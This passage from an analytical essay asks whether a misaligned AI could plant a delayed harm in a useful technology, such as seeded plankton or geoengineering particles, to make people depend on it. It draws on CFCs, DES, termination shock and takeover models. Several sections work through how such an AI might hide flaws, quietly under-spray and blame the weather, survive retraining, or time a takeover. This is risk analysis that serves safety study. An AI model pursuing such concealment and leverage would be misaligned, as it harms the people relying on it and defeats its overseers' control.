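The Boston doctors also had some luck, because a cancer almost unknown in young women stands out after a handful of cases. DES did other damage that was far more common and harder to trace. Robert Hoover and colleagues reported in 2011 that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women. Infertility has many causes, and few doctors would have thought to ask about a pill that a patient's mother took thirty years earlier. Researchers were following these women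 closely because of the cancer.

### Warnings that people ignored

Both cases appear in *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes, with 14 case studies in 2001 and 20 more in 2013. The subjects range from asbestos and leaded petrol to overfishing. In many of the cases, someone warned of the harm long before governments acted. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. For DES, an early warning came in 1938, when a French researcher reported that it caused breast cancer in mice.

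Midgley also invented leaded petrol. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that it would poison people so gradually that its use would be almost universal before the public noticed. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

One case in the 2013 volume is closer to the AI scenario because it involves deliberate concealment. The chemical company Chisso discharged mercury into Minamata Bay in Japan, and people who ate the fish developed a severe disease of the nervous system. Doctors officially reported the disease in 1956. In 1959 Hajime Hosokawa, who ran the company's hospital, fed factory waste to cats, and one of them fell ill in the same way. Chisso kept his result secret. University researchers independently identified mercury as the likely cause that same year, but Chisso kept the matter in dispute, which allowed it to continue discharging mercury until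 1968.

The agency's first lesson from the 2001 cases distinguishes risk from ignorance. People facing a risk know what might go wrong and can estimate how likely it is, whereas people facing ignorance don't know what to look for. Midgley could not have tested CFCs for ozone damage in 1930, because nobody had described the reaction. The agency therefore recommends long-term monitoring that does not depend on suspecting a particular harm. It also favours using several different technologies for the same purpose, so that an unexpected problem with one of them does less damage.

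These volumes establish that harm from a widely used product can be delayed by several decades, which is all the scenario's second step requires. They are weaker evidence for a harm that nobody suspects throughout that time. They also cannot show how common late harms are, because their editors mostly chose cases in which a warning had proved right. A fair count would also include false alarms and the many products that never hurt anyone.

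### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change or abandon a technology early in its life, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

CFCs are a good example. Giving them up in 1930 would have meant using the old refrigerants for a while longer. By 1974, CFCs were in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans across the world, and countries took another thirteen years to agree on a treaty limiting them.

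DES is a poor example of a technology that people depended on too much to give up. The drug did not prevent miscarriages, so doctors could have stopped prescribing it in any year with almost no loss, and from 1953 they had good evidence for doing so. They kept using it because they believed in it. People might come to trust an AI with a long record of good answers in the same way, and then be slow to react to early signs of harm even where reacting would be easy.

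Collingridge assumes that nobody knows about the harm at the start. In the planned version of the AI scenario, the AI knows about it during the only period when people could still choose something else. People face an ordinary case of Collingridge's dilemma, but the AI has the information that would resolve it. Better forecasting by people would reduce the AI's advantage, but Collingridge had little faith in forecasting and recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct when they go wrong.

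### Why these harms did not create lasting dependence

The damage from CFCs and DES was unintended, and people discovered it through clues that no one had tried to remove, such as the very rare cancer that DES caused and the CFCs that Lovelock could measure in the air. An AI that wanted to hide a harm could choose one that looked like a common illness and left no obvious trace. People may therefore be worse at finding delayed harms hidden by a capable opponent than the historical record suggests.

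An AI opponent, however, would have to predict the delayed harm from theory, because it cannot run a twenty-year experiment in five years any more than a drug company can. Molina and Rowland made such a prediction with 1970s chemistry and got the cause right, but they did not predict the ozone hole. If an AI relied on a similar prediction, the harm might appear early or never. And if theory is good enough for the AI to plan the harm, scientists or other AI systems might use it to find the harm, although whether people can check an AI's invention is a separate problem.

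The historical cases give the least support to the last part of the scenario, in which people come to need the supplier. Patients could do without DES, and any competent surgeon could operate on the cancers it caused. CFCs were much harder to give up, but once the Montreal Protocol created a market for substitutes, companies found them within a few years. Some electronics manufacturers replaced CFC solvents with cleaners made from citrus peel, and others changed their soldering so parts no longer needed cleaning.

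DuPont came closest to the AI's position. It was the largest producer of CFCs and a leader in developing their replacements, so it earned money from solving a problem it had helped to cause. But rivals such as the British company ICI sold their own substitutes, and governments could fine DuPont or close its plants. DuPont could charge for the new chemicals but had no way to demand political concessions.

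The substitutes later caused a problem too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not deplete the ozone layer, but some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide (Wang, 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, Xinhua news agency). In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well. People have replaced the same family of products twice, and no single supplier gained control over them either time.

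The ozone layer also needs no treatment. Once chlorine stops reaching it, natural processes remove the chlorine already there and sunlight makes new ozone. Recovery takes decades, but nobody has to manage it or can withhold it. In the plankton story, the sea would not clear by itself soon enough to save the fish. A late harm makes people dependent only if stopping the technology doesn't bring relief in time or does damage itself.

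## Could a remedy for global warming become unsafe to stop?

Giving up CFCs cost money but only helped the atmosphere. By contrast, if people used solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight) heavily and then stopped suddenly, decades of postponed warming could arrive within a few years.

### Why the cooling needs constant renewal

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spray tiny particles, or a gas such as sulphur dioxide that forms them, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Winds would spread the particles around the globe, and they would reflect a small fraction of sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a year or two in the same way.

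The particles gradually fall out of the stratosphere. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) assumes, based on measurements after volcanic eruptions, that their e-folding time, the time it takes for the amount to fall to about 37%, is about a year. If the spraying stopped, about 92% would remain after a month, half after about eight months and 14% after two years. To keep the amount steady, aircraft would have to deliver roughly as much material each year as the stratosphere already held. At the high end of the estimates, the paper puts the cost at $50 billion for the equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run it.

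Carbon dioxide lasts far longer than the particles, staying in the atmosphere for centuries to millennia (Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention*). The particles don't remove it, so while emissions continue, the gas keeps building up and the aircraft have more warming to cancel each decade.

### What happens if the spraying stops

Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the world by 0.25 °C a decade, and governments spray particles to hold the temperature steady for sixty years. By the end, the particles are offsetting 1.5 °C of warming. If governments reduce the spraying evenly over the next fifty years, that warming returns at 0.3 °C a decade. If the spraying stops suddenly, the pace depends on how quickly the land and oceans heat up.

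Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, measured how quickly warming returns when dimming stops, using 11 climate models running the same scenario. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year for 70 years. For the first 50, the modellers dimmed the sun enough to offset the warming effect, then restored full sunlight at once. In year 50, the simulated world was on average 0.12 °C warmer than before industrialisation, compared with 1.33 °C in runs without dimming. After full sunlight returned, the temperature gap between the two sets of runs shrank to 37% of its year-50 size in an average of 6.3 years.

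Applied to the 1.5 °C in the example, that result gives the following amounts of returning warming.

| Years since governments began to stop | Sudden stop | Even phase-out over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 5 | 0.8 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 10 | 1.2 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 20 | 1.4 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 50 | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |

Real particles already in the air would keep reflecting light after a sudden stop, so the warming would run about a year behind the table. Parker and Irvine also use a slower response, in which half of the eventual warming arrives within ten years. With that response, the first decade would bring 0.75 °C of warming instead of 1.2 °C.

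In 2007 the world was warming by about 0.2 °C a decade, according to Scientific American, and the rate has since risen to roughly 0.25 °C. A sudden stop would therefore cause warming at three to five times the present rate for ten years, plus any warming from new emissions. The fifty-year phase-out would add warming at slightly more than the present rate.

The sudden version is usually called termination shock, which Parker and Irvine define as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after solar geoengineering ends. One limit they suggest for "rapid" is an extra 0.2 °C a decade, which matches the fastest warming in an optimistic scenario of emission cuts. Phasing out a scheme at that pace would take 50 years for each degree of warming it hid, or 75 years in the example. By the same standard, people could switch off a scheme that hid 0.4 °C or less without a shock, because only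 about half of that warming would return in the first decade.

### What the simulations found

Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira published an early simulation of a sudden stop in 2007. Their model included the carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between air, land and sea, and assumed that emissions continued as usual. In *Transient climate-carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering*, Matthews and Caldeira (2008) report that warming after the stop reached up to 20 times the rate at the time, or about 4 °C a decade. Land and oceans in the model absorbed extra carbon dioxide while the planet stayed cool, and they warn that these stronger carbon sinks would make an abrupt end more serious.

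Jones and colleagues found a smaller jump. In the decade after the scheme stopped, their models warmed on average 4.1 times as fast as under rising carbon dioxide alone, with a range of 2.4 to 7 times. Much of the difference comes from the set-up, since the multiple depends on how much warming the scheme was offsetting and on the rate chosen for comparison. Warming was consistently fastest over land and at high latitudes across the 11 models. There was much less agreement about where rainfall would change, and none about whether plant growth would speed up or slow down.

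For wildlife, the speed of warming matters as much as the amount. *What is termination shock?*, a guide from SRM360, an information service on sunlight reflection, describes a study that simulated an abrupt end to fifty years of injections. To stay in a suitable climate, species would then have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming. Temperature zones on land moved at a median speed of about 10 kilometres a year after the simulated end, while animals have followed recent warming at less than 2 kilometres a year on average.

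Most of these experiments assume that a large scheme stops instantly and permanently. Modellers favour that scenario because it produces the clearest signal, and Jones and colleagues stress that theirs is not a projection. Milder interruptions have much smaller effects. SRM360's *Termination shock*, a graphic based on work by Farley and colleagues (2024), compares a permanent halt with a one-year interruption and notes that restarting within a few months could avoid the rapid warming.

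Tanaka and colleagues modelled a less abrupt end to these methods. In their simplified climate model, solar geoengineering, carbon dioxide removal and methane removal all began in 2040, and each provided the same cooling. The researchers then phased out one method at a time over five years, starting in 2050, 2060 or 2070. Temperatures always rebounded fastest when solar geoengineering was phased out. All the cooling from methane removal also disappeared, but more slowly, because extra methane takes about 12 years to decay. Carbon dioxide removal lost only part of its cooling effect.

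### Would anyone let it stop?

Parker and Irvine complained mainly that researchers had studied the damage from termination shock but neglected its likelihood. A shock would happen only if the scheme were offsetting a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months. Because particles linger and the oceans warm slowly, people would have at least several months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much.

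Parker and Irvine then consider what might cause a lasting halt. Terrorists would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, and would still fail if any capable country kept spare planes. An economic collapse would have to be enormous, since they calculate that world output could fall by 90% before the cost of geoengineering exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the twenty largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. A government opposed to geoengineering could end its own programme, but to cause a shock it would also have to prevent every other country from taking over.

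David Keith, a prominent researcher in the field, makes the same point in an interview reposted as *Termination shock analysis*. He expects unpleasant surprises from the technology but thinks a sudden end is unlikely, because all the larger countries would have to agree to stop. In his view, even governments that had opposed the scheme would want to keep the ability to run it.

The worst exception is a catastrophe that hits everyone. Parker and Irvine discuss a 2013 study by Baum and colleagues, which considers a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves no country able to fly the aircraft. Rapid warming would then hit survivors who were already struggling to grow food, and might conceivably turn a disaster into human extinction. Parker and Irvine accept the possibility but add that farming and medicine would fail in such a collapse too. That is fair, although losing farming or medicine would not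 release a problem that had built up while they were in use.

The argument that other countries would take over assumes that many could do so. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) examined a scheme to cool the world by 1 °C by mid-century, which would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft. According to the Salata Institute's *New paper*, they found ten states with the technical ability and only two, the United States and China, that could go ahead against strong opposition. Ten states are enough for a backup if some of them build the planes, but that backup would be less reliable if most of them relied on the same supplier.

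Other critics doubt that governments would behave so sensibly. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* argues that the long disputes over climate policy, and world politics since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, make a well-coordinated global scheme unlikely, and that researchers should study accidents and malicious use. Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, questions the hope that particles would hold off the worst heat while societies gave up fossil fuels. If societies kept burning those fuels, the hidden warming would grow, and phasing out the particles safely would take longer every year. Parker and Irvine themselves point to New Orleans and Fukushima, where people knew how to protect vital infrastructure but didn't.

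Parker and Irvine's case against a lasting halt is still fairly strong, because it needs only one capable government to act in its own interest. But that interest also makes the technology hard to abandon, which they call a "double-edged sword". Once a scheme is large, the countries it harms might be unable to stop it, and the threat of termination shock could keep everyone using it even after serious side effects came to light. The AI scenario requires this kind of lock-in, where a choice has become too damaging to reverse, but it doesn't require the shock to happen.

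### Dependence on upkeep and dependence on repair

Solar geoengineering would make people dependent on regularly replacing the particles, because they fall out of the atmosphere while the carbon dioxide stays. People would know this from the start, so they could train several crews, store spare parts and decide in advance how much warming to mask. The work would also change little from year to year, so a team that had done it once could do it again.

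In the plankton story, people depend on repair but do not learn this until the fish die. They have stored no spare microbe because they did not know there would be a poison. Backup aircraft protect people against a supplier that stops flying, but not against damage that nobody knows how to treat.

Delayed harm and termination shock can combine. Suppose an AI designs a new reflective particle that works better than sulphur. After thirty years of spraying, researchers find that the fallen particles collect in farm soil and stunt crops. If people stop spraying at once, they face termination shock. If they phase it out evenly over 75 years, they will release as much additional material as 37.5 years of full spraying would, and the total in the soil will more than double. An AI that could neutralise the particles in the soil would have considerable bargaining power.

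People would have a third choice, which is to keep the cooling but change the particle. The particles would need constant renewal because most would leave the air within two or three years, so crews could replace them with sulphur as they fell, without any gap in the cooling. Any harm that occurs only while the particles are aloft would fade over the same few years. A lasting need for repair would arise only if the damage built up somewhere else, such as in soil, water or living tissue, or if the AI's particle did something that no substitute could.

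Parker and Irvine doubt that harm worse than termination shock could escape notice while governments were testing the technology and slowly increasing its use. Their doubt is reasonable for damage that grows in step with the cooling, but less convincing for harm that appears after a long delay or only above some accumulated amount, as with the chemical in the lake.

Current research plans have the same limit. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, an organisation that works on sulphur-based injection, places three phases of study before any monitored cooling. These phases would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion in total and take 10 to 22 years if completed one after another. Their outdoor experiments concern how particles form and spread. Researchers could watch for unexpected effects of the cooling itself only in the last phase, once cooling has begun. Simulations can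 cover longer periods, but they are often still too short to capture slow responses, a gap that *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios* (2026) tries to fill. Simulations also cannot include chemical reactions that their programmers do not know about.

### What an AI would have to control

Inventing the technology would give an AI little leverage by itself, because sulphur is cheap and the basic method is public. Even the design of a new particle would be hard to keep secret once aircraft had scattered the particle around the world, since chemists could collect samples and try to copy it. The AI could keep its advantage for longer if it controlled the only factory with the know-how to make the particle in bulk. The manufacturer would then be in a similar position to China's magnet makers.

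Controlling the operation would be more useful to an AI. A large scheme would need continual decisions about how much to spray and at which latitudes, and governments might well leave these to an AI. Parker and Irvine note that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once, which would be very hard to do with a physical attack. An AI running the system could disable it without having to break in.

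The AI's leverage would then last until people could fly the aircraft without it. With spare planes and trained crews, that might take weeks, and serious warming would not begin for months. Without them, governments would need years to build a specialised fleet, and the table above shows about 0.8 °C of warming after five years. A backup would be worth paying for even if people never used it, because it would strengthen their position in any negotiation. At Parker and Irvine's prices, a complete second fleet would cost about as much as four years of spraying.

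The AI could also spray slightly too little and blame the weather. Because temperatures vary naturally from year to year, a shortfall large enough to matter politically might go unrecognised for some time. Measuring the particles would reveal the shortfall much sooner, provided that neither the instruments nor the people reading them depended on the same AI.

The AI would have leverage over repair only if it had knowledge that nobody else could acquire in time. It would not need to own a factory or fly a plane, and people could not take the knowledge from it by seizing equipment. This position is stronger than control of upkeep but harder to reach, because the AI must stay ahead of human scientists and rival AIs. To control upkeep, it needs only for people to hand over a routine job and neglect to keep a backup.

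### Carbon removal

The plankton in the made-up story remove carbon dioxide rather than reflect sunlight, which changes what happens when people stop seeding the oceans. In Tanaka and colleagues' simulations, ending carbon removal caused a moderate rebound because emissions were no longer being offset, but the carbon already removed stayed out of the air. If people stopped the seeding, they would lose future cooling but keep the cooling they had already gained.

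Tanaka and colleagues' result depends on their assumption that the carbon is stored permanently, but forests can burn and reservoirs can leak. *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes* finds that nearly all of temporary storage's effect on temperature has disappeared by 2100. Carbon stores that need upkeep create some dependence, although people would have much longer to respond to a leak over many decades than to particles falling out of the atmosphere.

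A carbon-removing remedy would therefore be a poor choice for an AI that wanted people to fear stopping the remedy. In the plankton story, all the dependence has to come from the hidden poison. With solar geoengineering, an AI could make its customers dependent without planting any flaw. But they would see the danger from the start, and governments that fear it can choose carbon removal instead or use geoengineering to mask only a small amount of warming.

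### The field in 2026

No government has decided to use solar geoengineering. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that the world still lacks the measuring tools needed to make that decision. Interest has nevertheless grown quickly. In October 2026, more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders from six continents met behind closed doors in Reykjavik for three days. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more open but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years earlier, hundreds of academics had signed a call to end public funding for research on the technology.

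One reason for the change is that the United Nations now regards the 1.5 °C limit as out of reach. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American environmental group, now supports research, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026). Opposition has also grown. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) records that between 2024 and 2026 many American states considered bills to ban or tightly restrict outdoor experiments and use. Arizona's governor vetoed one of them, calling it a response to a "non-existent problem".

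Private companies have already entered the field, with mixed success. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments. A government that built its scheme around one company's particle would face an ordinary hold-up problem, even without AI, unless it could still use sulphur. Make Sunsets, a much smaller start-up that sells "cooling credits", had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*.

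Rogue players, such as a lone company or billionaire, seem unlikely to take over the climate, according to research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). Rivalry between states is a more serious concern. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that governments and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage, while rules lag behind. Rivalry might at least lead several countries to build separate fleets, as Europe, China and Russia built their own satellite navigation systems, but it would also make them less willing to share what they learned about side effects.

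In *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), Zarakas, Chay and colleagues released detailed regional versions of climate simulations so that outsiders can study who might gain or lose. Scientists use AI to look for the effects of an injection. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) builds on work with explainable AI, in which researchers train a program to tell one simulated climate from another and then examine which features it relied on. In these studies, AI helps people detect what the particles do, while people choose the particles and the amounts.

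## Would a misaligned AI choose so slow a route?

People's dependence on a remedy would help a misaligned AI only if that AI, or another system with the same aims, were still running when the harm appeared. In the plankton story, the harm takes thirty years to appear, and at any time before then people could find the poison, retrain the AI or replace it.

### Why an AI might wait

The argument from instrumental goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot that cares only about chess and would try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean fewer games. Bostrom developed the argument at length in *Superintelligence*.

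That motive does not settle how long an AI would wait. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by seizing control. In his model the AI earns a reward *r* in every period it runs. It values each period's reward a little less than the last, by a factor γ, and people switch it off in any period with probability *p*. If it always obeys, it can expect a total of

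*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

If it seizes control at once, at a cost *C*, nobody can ever switch it off, and it can expect

γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*

When γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, obedience is worth about 50*r* to the AI, and takeover is worth 99*r* minus its cost. The AI therefore gains by rebelling whenever the cost is below about 49*r*. Nothing in the model changes from one period to the next, so an AI that would gain by rebelling has no reason to wait.

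But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt ends in shutdown. Even if trying had no other downside, the AI would need a better than 51% chance of success for rebelling to be better than obeying. An AI with a 1% chance today should behave well, but if people's growing dependence would raise that chance above 51%, the AI has a reason to encourage it.

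People also have little reason to resist a technology that seems helpful. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how well the American government could respond to threats from AI, describes a hypothetical AI that wins executives' trust through repeated research breakthroughs and attempts a takeover only once it has enough resources and influence to be confident of winning. A failed escape would expose such an AI at once, whereas a flawed design would expose it only if someone found the flaw and concluded that it was deliberate. An AI that chooses the slow route can also still take a better opportunity if one arises.

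### What thirty years would cost it

In that hypothetical, the breakthroughs work as promised, which raises a problem for the plankton plan. A poisoned remedy would give the AI more leverage later, but someone might find the poison, and a flawless remedy would win just as much trust without that risk.

A misaligned AI that chose a slow route would also risk being retrained before its plan succeeded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) sets out the conditions under which an AI in training would have reason to pretend to share its makers' aims, one of which is that it expects the threat of modification to end eventually. If it expects its makers to keep correcting it for thirty years, it has little reason to start a plan that only its present aims make attractive. An AI that wrongly expects the threat to end might start the plan anyway, then lose the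 aims that led it to do so.

The AI must also care about results that far away. If it values an outcome 5% less for each year of delay, an outcome in thirty years is worth 21% as much to it as the same outcome today. At 10% a year, it is worth 4%. Developers mostly train AI systems on tasks that take far less than a year, which does not directly reward patience on this scale. However, an aim such as "win as many chess games as possible" has no natural end date.

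An AI that can predict what dead plankton will do to the sea in thirty years may have quicker ways to gain power. It could probably find weaknesses in computer networks or make a great deal of money. The planned version of the scenario requires an AI with this foresight but few other ways to gain power.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that each year the flaw has a 97% chance of staying undiscovered and the AI's aims have a 90% chance of surviving in some running system. These figures are invented, but both sound favourable to the AI. After thirty years, the chance that nobody has found the flaw is 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40, and the chance that the aims survive is 0.90³⁰, or about 0.04. If the two are independent, the chance that the plan is still viable is about 1.7%.

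They may not be independent, since people who found the flaw would probably also retrain the AI. That overlap slightly raises the plan's chance of success, but even complete overlap could not raise it above 4%, the smaller of the two figures.

The result depends heavily on the length of the delay and on whether later systems inherit the aims.

| Delay | Aims survive each year with 90% chance | Aims survive each year with 99% chance | Successors always share the aims |
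|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 years | 26% | 67% | 74% |
| 30 years | 1.7% | 30% | 40% |

A three-year delay looks far better for the AI, but by then few people may have adopted the technology. Suppose adoption grows steadily to cover the whole world in twenty years, and leverage grows with it. With the original figures, the AI does best with a delay of a little over seven years. The technology would then have reached 37% of the world, and the plan would have a 37% chance of surviving. The expected leverage would be about eight times that of a thirty-year delay. If successors always shared its aims, the AI would do best to wait the full twenty years. It would not choose thirty years in either case, so a harm that an AI had planned would probably appear sooner than the damage from CFCs did.

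Planting more flaws would not help the AI much. If it hid one in each of ten inventions, and finding any of them led people to inspect the rest, the chance of all ten staying hidden for thirty years would be about one in 9,000.

In this calculation, the poison still reaches the fisheries without warning in 40% of cases. In nearly all of those, the aims behind it are gone by then. No one would exploit the damage, but people would still have to face it, perhaps with no one who knew how to repair it.

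### Whether successors would keep the aims

Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI in March 2028 that is too weak to take over. A more capable model replaces it nine months later. At that pace, there would be forty replacements in thirty years.

The weak AI could still benefit if later systems had similar aims, which is possible if the same company trains them in similar ways. But models with many different aims could perform well in training, and developers could change the training data between models to make a match less likely. An AI that cares specifically about its own survival would gain nothing from a successor with similar aims.

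A misaligned AI could also hope that a later AI would reward it for its help, although the two could not agree on terms in advance. Or it could try to shape its successor's aims during training. Redwood Research doubts that this would usually work, because the AI would have to control another AI's aims in secret, which its own makers had failed to do openly. The legal scholar Peter Salib has similarly argued that an AI may avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the improved version's goals.

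Copies of an AI are more likely than its successors to keep its goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an extract from Omohundro's later work, notes that a system can protect itself by spreading copies widely. The system would still want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of the copies' commitment. An old copy could keep the original aims for thirty years, but it would also have to remain the only system able to design the microbe.

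The plan could still be rational for an AI with no better option. Redwood Research counts a misaligned AI as "early" if its chance of gaining significant control of the future is no more than about 1%, and 1.7% is higher than that. People could make the plan less attractive by offering the AI a deal, such as money held by a foundation for its benefit in return for revealing its misalignment. The main obstacle is convincing the AI that they would pay.

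### Does fast progress help or hurt?

If AI improves quickly, developers will replace old models sooner and have better tools for finding flaws early. If the AI's aims had only an even chance of surviving each year, the thirty-year plan would have less than one chance in a billion of succeeding. Rival systems would also learn to design the microbe, but the ocean current would not carry the poison any faster.

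An AI that expected rapid progress would have reason to drop the plan. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once AI systems can do all AI research themselves. If that point is only a few years away, the AI would not need the plankton if its aims survived until then, and would gain nothing from them if its aims did not.

Fast progress could still favour a quicker version of this route. If AI systems largely train their own successors, people have fewer chances to change the aims that each system passes to the next. And if industries learn to adopt inventions within a few years, a three-year delay before the harm appears might be long enough to create dependence.

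The thirty-year version is most likely to succeed if progress nearly stops soon after the AI gives its answer, because then nothing replaces the AI and nobody catches up with it. An international halt to training new models could have this effect if a misaligned AI were already in use, unless people used the time to examine it thoroughly.

### Sceptics of power-seeking

The argument so far assumes that a misaligned AI would seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it no matter what they must sacrifice. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival,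 which may serve one of an AI's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

Thorstad also doubts that training will produce AIs with aims as extreme as the argument requires. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. A model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do, but this one counts against the older idea that an AI would take its goal too literally to see the objection.

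Thorstad's bank robbery example works better against the planned version than the opportunistic one. An AI would have to put almost no weight on the people who will go hungry to poison the sea on purpose. Asking for more hardware after an accidental poisoning is closer to raising prices in a shortage, which people with ordinary scruples sometimes do.

Even writers who defend the argument acknowledge limits on what it can predict. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, but concedes that a motive of unknown strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves that power is useful in a precise sense to an agent with randomly chosen goals. He also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. The theory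 predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The AI has no such chance at the start of the plankton story, so the theory gives little reason to expect it to offer a technology with delayed harms rather than try to escape or simply behave well. The theory predicts more about what the AI would do once the world's fisheries depend on it.

Predicting a particular method is harder still. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses "Vingean uncertainty", named after Vernor Vinge. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew that it would try to win but could not predict its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was. Similarly, someone could be confident that a very capable misaligned AI would gain power and still have no good reason to expect it to use the plankton method.

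*Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of these arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, lists three ways AI systems might gain great power. They might be far more capable than people, they might be very numerous and cooperate, or people might hand them power because they are useful. The plankton story relies mostly on the last. The review also raises the objection that the goals developers actually give AI systems matter more than what would be true of most possible goals. It concludes that whether advanced AI is likely to seek power is "unsettled". Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 review of the evidence quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

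### A place among the pathways

Some researchers have tried to map the routes to disaster. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers developed to trace how failures combine in systems such as nuclear power plants. For a catastrophe to happen in their model, six conditions must all hold:

- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
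- People build an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The plankton scenario fits this tree badly. The AI gains its power without improving itself. In the tree, people lose control of a superintelligence either because they never contained it or because it escaped. But restricting an AI to answering questions counts as containment, and the AI in the scenario never breaks that restriction, so the tree would need another branch for an AI that gains control while contained. The last condition would also look different, because people still have the means to punish the AI, but using them would do people too much harm.

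Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves too fast for anyone to intervene, from a soft one, which leaves people time to respond. An AI would hardly need a thirty-year plan after a hard takeoff. In a soft takeoff, it has a reason to be patient, but people also have time to catch up.

They put no probabilities on the tree because too many of the quantities were highly uncertain. Its structure still helps us interpret the 1.7%, because alternative routes add to the total risk. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. A low figure for the plankton is therefore weak evidence about the danger from misaligned AI as a whole.

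### Can a better model settle it?

A more detailed model could replace the invented numbers, but it might be impossible to solve. Kovarik and colleagues start from the idea that an inaccurate model can still be useful for testing an argument, as long as it includes whatever the argument relies on. If someone says that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't be used to test that claim.

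They apply this to the claim that nearly any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. The things people care about cannot be simple labels in the model, so a world where the AI picks between actions called "help" and "harm" is useless. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything, and extinction must be a possible outcome. The AI also needs some way around its restrictions, so the model must include at least one of four features: other agents that react flexibly, a way for the AI to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the world and so open to tampering, or processes the AI's designer did not know about.

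A model of the plankton scenario could leave out extinction, but it would have to include both ocean chemistry that people do not know about and the ability of governments and rival AIs to react.

To prove anything, experts would also have to find the AI's near-optimal strategy and confirm rigorously that it is near-optimal. Each of the other requirements makes this harder. The real world meets all of them but is far too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether AI poses a real risk of extinction, because experiments could require building the dangerous system first. Saklakov's formulas are short enough to write in a line each, but only because they leave out so much of the real world. He assumes that takeover is a single action that always works and that the chance of shutdown never changes, and the thirty-year calculation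 is simplified even further.

Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into independent parts that simpler models can handle. Oceanographers could study how long a poison stays below the surface, for instance, without any theory of AI. The AI's motive and its chances of success are harder to separate, because a system clever enough to hide the flaw is also more likely to have a faster route to power.

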